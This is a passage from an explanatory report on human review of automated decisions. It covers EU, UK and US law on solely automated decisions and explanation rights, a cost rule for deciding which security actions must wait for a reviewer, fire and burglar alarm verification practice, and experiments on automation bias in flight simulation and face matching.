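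In the CJEU's later case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. This may suggest that the bar for a significant effect is fairly low, but it is weak support because the court was ruling on what the explanation had to contain and didn't separately examine how badly the refusal affected her.

When police stop someone after a match, a separate EU directive on law enforcement applies, with its own restriction on solely automated decisions.

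### When the alert is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

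The CJEU rejected that division of roles. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency that knows how the score was produced would not have to explain it to the customer, and the bank might have to give an explanation without having the information to do so.

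The SCHUFA ruling could apply to security companies. A company might, for example, run a shared watchlist for several shop chains and send matches to their guards, who turn away 98 of every 100 people matched. Under the ruling's reasoning, the match could count as the decision even though a guard speaks to the shopper. The security company would then need an exception under Article 22 and would have to explain the match.

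It is uncertain how far SCHUFA applies to shops. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores, so a shopper would need similar evidence about the guards. SCHUFA also involved a separate company that produced the score. If a shop runs the software and employs the guards itself, the same organisation holds the information and makes the decision. A court would then more naturally ask whether the guards' review was meaningful, and might well reach the same result.

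A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence. Where nearly all alerts are correct, as in the Western Australian police trial, reviewers will confirm almost everything whether or not they check the alerts carefully. A court that considered only the agreement rate would therefore penalise accurate systems. It would learn far more from how reviewers handled the wrong alerts and what they checked before deciding.

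### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In the Dutch courts, a group of London drivers tested what human review means. Supported by a drivers' union, they asked Uber and a rival, Ola, to explain the software that assigned passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, told them the decision was final.

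In 2021, an Amsterdam court found that these deactivations were not fully automated and denied the drivers information about the algorithm (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that outcome on 4 April 2023. Uber maintained that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that these investigations were much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based a decision on a conversation with a blocked driver.

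Uber's reviewers may have been conscientious, but the company couldn't prove it. A company in that position would need to show who reviewed the case, what they saw, and how often their conclusions differed from the software's. The court later found that Uber had not fully complied with the ruling and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

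The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests but refused one driver's. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not everything.

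Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. A person can need an explanation just as much when a human made the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm. Austria's data protection authority had taken a wider view of the right in 2020. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, narrowed this gap in protection by treating some scores as decisions in themselves. A refused person still has a weaker claim, however, when a reviewer has really considered the case.

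### What makes human involvement meaningful

Metikoš summarises the European guidelines as requiring more than symbolic involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to the compliance vendor Dastra, the Dutch authority in the 2026 Uber case described human intervention as a real power to overturn the algorithm's decision that people actually use.

The sensible reading of "actually exercise" is that the reviewer considers each case and overturns the decision when the evidence calls for it. It shouldn't mean a quota of reversals, because a reviewer of a very accurate system might rightly overturn only two decisions a year.

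An operator who approves a picture in under a second would struggle to meet this test, and so would a guard who needs a manager's permission to let someone in. A guard who compares the camera image with the watchlist photo, asks the shopper about the match and can admit them on the spot would probably meet it. These are judgements about how the law is likely to apply, since the guidelines set no minimum viewing time or reversal rate.

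### What the explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers, and about those decisions' consequences for them. Scholars long disputed whether this includes a right to have a particular decision explained, and the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

Dun & Bradstreet, the credit assessor, explained its assessment to the woman the mobile operator had refused by saying that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed that she had very good credit, although the actual check had found her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and a year of comparable scores, so that the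 woman could check the explanation.

The CJEU took a more practical approach, requiring the controller to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but the controller can't refuse to explain because the process is complex. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change.

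Counterfactual explanations suit some refusals better than others. A customer learns something useful from "We would not have locked your account if you had confirmed the payment on your registered phone", but not from "We would have let you in if your face had looked different". A wrongly matched shopper would learn more from seeing which photo the software matched, when and why the shop put the person in it on its watchlist, and how the shop checked the match. However, the shop may have to blur or withhold the photo because it shows someone else.

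In such conflicts, including those over trade secrets, the CJEU requires the controller to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR precludes a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. A shop therefore can't refuse an explanation just by saying that the vendor's algorithm is confidential. Its contract should require the vendor to help with explanations, since the shop may not have the necessary information itself.

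### Article 86 and a proposal to change Article 22

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. On request, a deployer that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A shopper could use this right even after two guards had carefully confirmed the match.

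Sources disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. According to *Right to explanation*, a post on an AI law blog, the two don't differ significantly in scope, while *Déjà vu?*, an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection. The second view fits the wording better, given that the Amsterdam court denied explanations of decisions that weren't fully automated. Article 86 applies only where the GDPR or another EU law doesn't already provide the right. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025) predicts that courts will draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret Article 86.

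Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. An engineer refused entry by a power station's perimeter system would have no claim under it, even if that system is high-risk. People refused by face-recognition gates at offices or by ordinary account locks are mostly excluded too, because those systems aren't high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a person probably can't rely on it before the postponed rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027.

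Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then defend an automatic lock more easily because it wouldn't have to show that staff couldn't have checked it first. The proposal appears not to have become law by early December 2026, so the existing text and the two CJEU rulings still apply.

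### The United Kingdom

The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The EU prohibits significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions, whereas the UK now generally allows them if the controller tells people about the decision and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

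This helps a bank that locks accounts automatically much more than a shop that matches faces, because the UK kept tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric identification. The Act also created *recognised legitimate interests*, such as detecting crime, which a controller can rely on without weighing them against the person's interests. A controller that relies on one can't let software make significant decisions alone.

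The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires controllers to consider how much profiling contributed to the decision. In its established guidance, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against all available data and other relevant factors. Reviewers must also have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The regulator has been revising its guidance to fit the new law, so a UK organisation should check the current version before settling its review procedure.

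### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and their test for this is easier to apply than anything in the text of the GDPR. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

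Where the rules apply, people can generally expect notice before the business uses the technology, a way to opt out, and an explanation of how it reached a decision about them. A business can often offer, instead of an opt-out, an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

Significant decisions include those on work, housing, education, healthcare and financial services, but not entry to an ordinary shop. A worker who is effectively suspended because a gate won't open might qualify. The bank customer would have more difficulty, because California's privacy act exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law covers.

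Colorado's 2024 AI law went further by covering systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, even if a human made that decision. After an adverse decision, a deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. But legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they reportedly replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, due to start on 1 January 2027. The replacement reportedly keeps notice, correction and human review as its core. A deployer should confirm the current text and start date before building a procedure around either version.

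The 2024 law didn't list ordinary shopping either. A wrongly refused shopper in these states would have to rely on other law, such as the consumer protection law that the Federal Trade Commission used against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

### A notice to one refused customer

The following notice is an invented example for an EU bank that suspects someone has taken over a customer's account. It assumes that the bank qualifies for an exception under Article 22, since a well-worded notice doesn't make a prohibited decision lawful. It wouldn't suit cases of suspected money laundering, where the law may forbid the bank from revealing its suspicions.

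The notice states the facts that led to the lock but leaves out the scoring formula, which the CJEU doesn't consider a sufficient explanation anyway. The bank should send the notice to contact details it verified before the suspicious login, so that an intruder doesn't learn how to avoid the next lock.

> Dear Ms Novak, our fraud detection software locked your current account at 18:42 on Friday 4 December 2026. No employee reviewed the decision first. You can't withdraw cash or make payments for now, but you can still receive money. The software compared this evening's activity with the devices you normally use and your payments over the past 12 months. Someone logged in from a phone you had not used before and, four minutes later, ordered a transfer of €2,900 to a new recipient. That combination caused the lock. The software would not have locked your account if you had approved the transfer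 on your registered phone. If you ordered the transfer, or think we have made a mistake, you can call the number on the back of your card at any time. An employee with the authority to unlock your account will listen to your explanation and review the case within two hours of your call. If you urgently need money for food, medicine or rent, you can tell them during the call. If they keep the lock in place, they will send you their reasons and explain how to contest the decision. You can ask us for a copy of the data we used and have any errors corrected. You can also complain to the data protection authority, whose contact details are below, or go to court, without waiting for our review.

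## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

The law rarely specifies which actions must wait for a person. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but does not require that person to be present for every action. Organisations mostly have to decide for themselves when prior review is worth the delay.

Operators should decide separately for each action whether it must wait for a person, because a single weapon alert might both lock the outer doors and send armed police. If the "weapon" is an umbrella, the locked doors cause a few minutes of confusion, but the police call could lead officers to point guns at a teenager.

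### What to estimate

A designer needs to estimate or find out six things about each action:

- The harm of acting on a false alarm, including harm to the person it concerns.
- The harm of delay when the threat is real. This depends on how long reviews take on a busy night, which may be much longer than the vendor's best-case figure.
- The harm of a miss.
- Reversibility, which is high for an account lock and low for an armed police response.
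- Volume, which affects the cost of each review and how long alerts wait in the queue.
- Whether the reviewer would have evidence that the system lacks, such as live video, a phone line to the site, or the knowledge that the drama club is rehearsing. A reviewer who sees only the picture that the software has already scored is less likely to correct it.

Reviewers also need enough time to assess an action before it is taken. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that build and test software, recommends queuing an action for review only if a competent reviewer can finish before the decision window closes. Otherwise, the system should act alone within limits people set in advance. For example, a "confirm" button provides no protection if a reviewer needs 40 seconds and the action is useless after 20.

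### A cost rule

Let *p* be the precision of the alerts, *a* the share of false alerts that the reviewer cancels, and *b* the share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly cancels. Let *F* be the loss from acting on a false alarm, *D* the loss from delaying the response to a real threat, *M* the loss from a miss, and *r* the resources used by one review. All four are in the same arbitrary unit, since only their ratios matter.

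If the system acts at once, it responds to every false alert, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F* per alert. With prior review, it responds only to the false alerts that the reviewer fails to cancel, which cost (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*F*. But review delays the response to the true alerts that the reviewer confirms, turns the others into misses, and takes up staff time. Comparing the two totals shows that prior review pays when

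(1 − *p*)·*a*·*F* > *p*·[(1 − *b*)·*D* + *b*·*M*] + *r*.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense the review adds. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, similarly used expected costs to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

Suppose that *p* is 0.087, as in the million-event example, and that the reviewer cancels 90% of false alerts and 5% of true ones. A miss costs 200 and a review costs 0.1. All the costs here are invented.

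For an armed police response, let *F* be 10 and *D* be 5. The left side is 0.913 × 0.9 × 10, or about 8.2. The right side is 0.087 × (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200) + 0.1, or about 1.4. The left side is much larger, so review is clearly worthwhile.

For a fire alarm, let *F* be 1, because a needless evacuation is mostly a nuisance, and *D* be 50, because fires spread quickly. The left side falls to about 0.8 and the right side rises to about 5.1, so the alarm should sound at once. Even an instant review would do more harm than good in this example. With *D* at zero, the right side would still be about 1.0, mostly because the reviewer would occasionally cancel the alarm for a real fire.

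These results can change with the inputs. If the weapon detector improved until more than about 37% of its alerts were correct, the harm from delays and wrongly cancelled alerts would outweigh the benefit of reviewing alerts before an armed response. But someone who worries more about a fatal encounter might set *F* at 50, and review would then be worthwhile until about 75% of alerts were correct. The value of *F* is partly an ethical judgement, so the organisation should record who chose it and why.

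An action that gives good results on average can also, in rare cases, be disastrous. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and an organisation could reasonably decide never to send armed police in response to an alert that no person has reviewed, even if acting without review gives better results on average.

### What one reviewer does to 1,095 alerts

If the same reviewer checks the 1,095 alerts in the million-event example, the reviewer cancels 900 of the roughly 1,000 false alerts and lets 100 through. The reviewer also confirms about 90 of the 95 true alerts and cancels about five. Police therefore respond about 190 times instead of 1,095, and precision rises from 8.7% to about 47%. Total misses rise from five to about 10, because the true alerts the reviewer cancels add to the five threats the software never flagged.

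Raising the software's threshold was the other way to cut false alarms in that example. The table compares the options using the costs for an armed response.

| Arrangement | False responses | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 |
| One reviewer | 100 | 10 | 3,500 |
| Higher threshold, no reviewer | 100 | 20 | 5,000 |

The reviewer and the higher threshold produce the same number of false responses, but the reviewer misses half as many threats. This advantage depends on the reviewer being as accurate as the example assumes. A reviewer who approved everything would add about 0.5 per alert in delay and staff time without preventing any false responses.

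Alert volume affects the comparison by changing the cost of each review and the time an alert waits for one. Spread over a year, the 1,095 alerts would come to three a day, and a school that kept its own reviewer on duty for them would pay a great deal per alert. Review would still be worthwhile in the armed-response example if each one cost less than about 6.9, roughly two-thirds of the cost of a false response. A centre that serves many schools can spread the cost, but several alerts may then arrive at once and wait in a queue, which increases *D*.

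### Fire alarms

The American fire alarm code, NFPA 72, follows the same logic as the fire example. Rietz (2017) explains in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* that under the 2016 edition, bells and lights must normally start within 10 seconds after a detector activates, without anyone checking first.

The code permits exceptions if the local authority approves. In a *positive alarm sequence*, trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal at the control panel, then 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they miss either deadline, or if a second detector activates, the alarm sounds throughout the building. This gives staff a veto window with a sensible default, because people are told to evacuate if nobody is at the panel. The second detector also limits the damage if the investigator is slow or looks in the wrong room.

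A *presignal* system can let a person review a fire signal before the general alarm sounds. The first signal goes only to a constantly attended place, such as a control room, and somebody there has to activate the general alarm. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) says that such systems may be undesirable because they need human intervention. According to Rietz, the code sets no time limit for the person to act, and authorities rarely approve presignal systems.

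Rietz suggests that positive alarm sequences could suit stadiums, professional theatres and operating rooms, all places where a false evacuation does unusual harm. In the fire example, review would become worthwhile if *F* rose from 1 to a little over 6, which seems plausible for a crowded stadium or a patient in the middle of surgery. A theatre could also limit the delay to performances with stage smoke.

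The code also limits automatic delays. *Alarm verification* automatically holds a detector's signal for up to 60 seconds to see whether it persists. Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition allows this feature only where nuisance alarms have occurred or the environment makes them likely.

Rietz argues that the remedy for frequent nuisance alarms is to repair the system, not to delay its warnings. The same applies to AI alerts. If a camera flags the same umbrella stand every morning, someone should move the camera or the stand before hiring another reviewer.

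### Burglar alarms

Nearly all burglar alarms are false, so some cities have adopted *verified response*, under which police come only after someone has confirmed an actual or attempted break-in, in person or by video. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, studied Salt Lake City, which introduced the rule in December 2000. In 2000, police responded to 9,439 alarms, of which 64 were valid, a precision of 0.7%. In 2001 they responded to 898, most of them false panic, robbery and duress alarms, so the city apparently still sent police to people who had signalled that they were in danger.

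Before the change, police took an average of 40 minutes to reach a burglar alarm because they gave such calls low priority. Private guards typically arrive in six to 15 minutes, and the police then treated a verified break-in as a top-priority call. For a real burglary, checking first may therefore have brought help sooner, making *D* negative. The guard also had better evidence than the alarm company, since a person at the building can see whether a window is broken.

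Other emergency calls may have benefited. Blackstone and colleagues report that the average time from dispatch to arrival for top-priority calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002, even though the number of patrol officers also fell. Road building could explain some of the improvement. An early account from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001) describes a drop from five minutes to three, so the two sources must have measured response times differently.

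The effect on burglary is more controversial. SecurityInfoWatch, an industry news site, noted that a survey favourable to verified response showed burglary rates rising by 13% in Salt Lake City and 14.4% in Fremont, California, after the policy began. Blackstone and colleagues also report an early rise in Salt Lake City, from 2,169 burglaries in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002. Burglaries returned to their 2000 level by 2005 and were 20% below it in 2016.

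To estimate what would have happened without the policy, Blackstone and colleagues built a "synthetic" Salt Lake City from the data of similar cities that hadn't adopted it. They found that verified response was associated with 26% fewer burglaries and 87% fewer police responses to alarms per year. They don't claim that the policy caused these differences, and few cities had usable data. The evidence that verified response saves police time is strong, much stronger than the evidence that it reduces burglary. The figures also give little support to predictions of a lasting crime wave.

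The results also depended on enforcement. Across eight cities, false alarms reported to police fell by 7% to 97% within two years. The smallest fall was in Broomfield, Colorado, which rarely imposed fines and still let officers respond to alarms at their discretion. Los Angeles considered responding only to verified alarms but chose to penalise repeat offenders instead. The Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist* reported that officials said the policy had reduced calls, but that 96% of dispatched alarm calls were still false, almost the same share as before.

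Review also moved some costs from taxpayers to alarm owners, who usually paid $35 for a guard's visit. The police had estimated their own cost at $60 per response. Blackstone and colleagues compared five-year averages before and after the change and found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62%, so some people may have gone without an alarm. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the International Association of Chiefs of Police recommends a cheaper check, in which the alarm company verifies the alarm by telephone or other electronic means before requesting a response.

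### Alarm levels and unconfirmed weapons

American monitoring centres can also vary the check with the evidence. The Monitoring Association, their trade body, publishes a voluntary standard for burglar alarms, TMA-AVS-01. As the association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* page explains, it has five levels:

- Level 0: no call to the police.
- Level 1: a call with little or no additional information.
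- Level 2: a person is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent.
- Level 3: a confirmed threat to property.
- Level 4: a confirmed threat to life.

In a draft of the Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), every intrusion signal starts at level 1. At levels 1 and 2, operators try to reach the customer before they call the police. At level 3 they may call at once if local rules and the site's instructions allow it, and at level 4 they call immediately. This broadly fits the cost rule, because better evidence raises *p* and a threat to life raises *D* and *M*. The customer's instructions alone can't raise an alarm's level, so customers can't label every alarm life-threatening.

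The Monitoring Association's newer standard for weapons and other active threats, the *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the rule. It includes a category, Group C, for weapon detections that no human has confirmed. The monitoring centre calls the police first and contacts the premises "at some time after". If the alert turns out to be false, the centre updates the police. The review therefore comes after a call that might send armed officers, whereas in the example it was worthwhile to review such an action beforehand.

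The best argument for the standard is that seconds matter in a shooting, and that the police learn that nobody has confirmed the weapon, so they could send a patrol to look instead of an armed team, which would lower *F*. The standard also defines Group C cases as having a "high probability" of a threat to life. An alert stream with a precision of 8.7% doesn't meet that description, so a centre that applied Group C to such alerts would be treating them as more reliable than they are.

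The category above it, Group B, is misleadingly labeled "Human confirmed", because the procedure also accepts confirmation by analytics software. A police dispatcher who hears "Group B" might wrongly assume that a person has looked at the picture. The call should state whether a person or software confirmed the weapon.

A school can change the default order because, under the standard, a site's special instructions take precedence. Its contract could require a human check before the call to police. The contract should also specify what happens if no reviewer answers within, say, 20 seconds.

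### Locked accounts and exit doors

A suspicious login usually justifies an immediate lock, because an intruder can copy files or move money within minutes and an administrator can restore access later. Suppose the precision and reviewer are the same as before, the harm from delay is 10, and the harm from a miss is 50. If the owner can clear a wrong lock with a phone prompt, *F* might be 1. Reviewing each alert before locking would then prevent 0.8 of harm and add 1.1, so the system should lock first.

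If the lock lasts all weekend, *F* might be 5, and prior review would be favoured by 4.1 to 1.1. An organisation could have someone review locks beforehand or release wrongly locked accounts faster. Faster release is often better because it limits the harm to the owner without giving the intruder more time. A bank could also block only new transfers and leave card payments working.

Automatic locking is riskier for some accounts. Locking a doctor out of patient records during a shift could endanger a patient, and a rule that locks every administrator would leave nobody able to correct it. Organisations therefore commonly exempt a closely monitored emergency account from the automatic rules. An attacker may also trigger locks to disrupt the business, so a person should review a sudden surge in locks even if each one looks routine.

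Exit doors shouldn't depend on the cost rule. Building codes generally require that people inside can open them without a key or special knowledge. Some codes allow a short delay, but typically require the lock to release at once when the fire alarm activates or the power fails. Neither the software nor a reviewer should be able to keep someone from escaping, because both might be wrong or unavailable during a fire.

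A lockdown should therefore stop people from entering but not from leaving. Someone fleeing an attacker outside may still find the door locked. *What still requires human judgement in the age of AI-driven security systems*, an article in a security trade magazine, suggests that automated lockdowns may need a supervisor's approval in some buildings. A site with a staffed front desk could lock at once and have the staff let people in, but a site without one might have more reason to wait for approval.

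### The dispute over mandatory review

Some people would require prior review for every serious action rather than leave the matter to a calculation. Security executives interviewed for the same trade article argue that software recognises patterns but can't fully interpret intent. Kurt Takahashi, who runs the monitoring company Netwatch, says that operators know what is normal at a site. In the article's example, a person loitering at a fence may be a delivery driver waiting for clearance. These executives have products and monitoring services to sell, but a reviewer who knows the site can correct errors that the software can't.

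A stronger reason for a fixed rule is that the organisation setting the value of *F* usually doesn't bear the harm. A shop may count a wrongful removal as five awkward minutes, even if the shopper remembers it for years. A rule that no one may be arrested or excluded on an unreviewed match prevents the shop from justifying a removal by underestimating that harm. The rule is also easier to audit than six disputed estimates. But it only requires someone to look at the match, and doesn't ensure that they have the time or evidence to correct a mistake. It would also do harm if applied to fire alarms.

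Supporters of automating decisions and reviewing them later first cite the workload. In ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, Jordan Hill, a co-founder of the security software company HiveWatch, proposes that AI handle the 90% of situations that follow established patterns and pass the exceptions to people. Hill says some security teams have cut the time to resolve alarms by more than 90%. This figure is not evidence of accuracy, because a program that wrongly dismissed every alarm would also resolve them quickly.

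*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a better argument for later review. It distinguishes a person who must take part in each decision from one who monitors the system and can intervene. Someone who monitors the system may protect people better than someone who takes part in each decision but merely approves whatever appears on the screen. Similarly, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that organisations can't have both the full time savings of automation and careful human review of the same work. But it is mainly about general-purpose AI that takes over an officer's analysis. It accepts that people can oversee narrow tools by judging whether an output makes sense in context, and a gun detector is a narrow tool.

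The cost rule also doesn't account for a weakness of later review. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An organisation that locks accounts before a person reviews the decision should therefore review every lock without waiting for a complaint.

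Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight required. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase "human in the loop" can reassure the public and help organisations avoid accountability even when no one explains what the human does.

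One reply to the first flaw is that an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. In the armed-response example, review is worthwhile even if the reviewer cancels only about 15% of false alerts, provided they wrongly cancel no more than 5% of true ones. Also, much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores used by judges and social workers, who can't see whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a reviewer with a clear video can often see that a "gun" is a phone. This reply is weaker for face matches, where the reviewer may have to compare two poor pictures of strangers.

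The second flaw, which is harder to answer, is that the cost rule assumes the organisation will run the system either way. Suppose that only 10 of the million events are real threats and that nobody would notice them without the system. Having no system would then cost 2,000 in missed threats. The unreviewed system would cost about 10,100, nearly all of it from false responses, while the reviewed system would cost about 1,300. The system is therefore worth running only with the reviewer. If the reviewer cancelled only half of the false alerts, the cost would rise to about 5,300 and the organisation would do better to switch the system off. The reviewer would have to cancel about 83% of them for the system to break even.

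An organisation does what Green criticises if it cites its reviewer to justify such a system but has never measured how well that person performs. Green proposes that government agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and wait for the public to review and approve the justification before they begin. He doesn't propose abolishing human oversight or banning all government algorithms. These requirements might be excessive for a supermarket's office door, but they seem proportionate for a school's alarm system that can summon armed police.

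Other researchers would keep the reviewer and add people with wider powers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight by people who can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce legal and contractual duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests varying the level of review with the stakes and requiring individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people. Both approaches allow some actions to go ahead without a reviewer. For weapon alerts, the most defensible arrangement is probably to warn staff at once, hold the armed response briefly while a reviewer checks live video, and give someone else the authority to turn the detector off if the reviewers' results don't justify keeping it on.

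## Experiments on how people respond to automated alerts

Suppose software watches a school's cameras for guns and a reviewer checks its alerts. The reviewer may confirm a wrong alert because the software raised it, which psychologists call a *commission error*, or overlook a gun in plain view because the software didn't flag it, which they call an *omission error*. They attribute both to over-reliance on the software. After a month of false alerts about umbrellas, the reviewer may also dismiss an alert for a real gun. This is called alarm fatigue, or the "cry wolf" effect. Researchers have mostly studied over-reliance and alarm fatigue separately, although the same reviewer can experience both in one shift.

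### Students in a flight simulator

Research on over-reliance began in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

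Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Across the trials, 100 events required the student to press a button, for instance when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced most of these events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

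Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Students without the aid received no instructions, so the 65% has no comparison group.

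The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. There were about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The losses would outweigh the gains if, for example, the 88 events were routine and the 12 included a fire.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced 81%. So people can over-rely on a system they consider mediocre, and a reviewer who tells an auditor "I never trust it completely" may still follow its mistakes.

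Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this line of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attributed both kinds of error mainly to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people check the automated one less, especially if it usually works. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably remove it.

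Some people act on an alert without looking at the other evidence, some look but discount what contradicts the alert, and some look straight at the contradiction without taking it in. Auditors would have trouble identifying the last group, because a log would show that the reviewer opened the picture and spent ten seconds on it.

### Telling people what the algorithm decided

Face matching is much closer to the work of a guard at a shop door. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343 of them. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it was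 an earlier decision, made by a computer for one group and by a human for the other. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right only half of the time.

| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
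| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed people's answers, and a label attributed to a human had the same effect as one attributed to a computer. But most of the errors would have happened without the labels. Volunteers accepted 25% of false matches that were labeled as matches, while other volunteers, who saw no labels, accepted 19%. Hiding the algorithm's verdict from reviewers would therefore prevent only a small share of the errors, because the main problem is that strangers' faces are hard to compare.

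Researchers disagree about how the labels work. In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann also found that people followed the labels, and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Howard and colleagues found no such loss, but the labels did change how much similarity people required before they answered "same". A less distracting screen might help if the labels draw attention away from the faces, but not if the label itself lowers the similarity a reviewer requires.

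The algorithm's influence also grows when faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). A guard has a similar difficulty judging the face of a shopper in a cap and scarf.

The verdicts in these experiments were mostly arbitrary, whereas real systems are much more accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 online participants an aid that was right on 92.3% of 78 face pairs, and told them so. Participants first judged each pair without the aid, then saw its answer and gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%.

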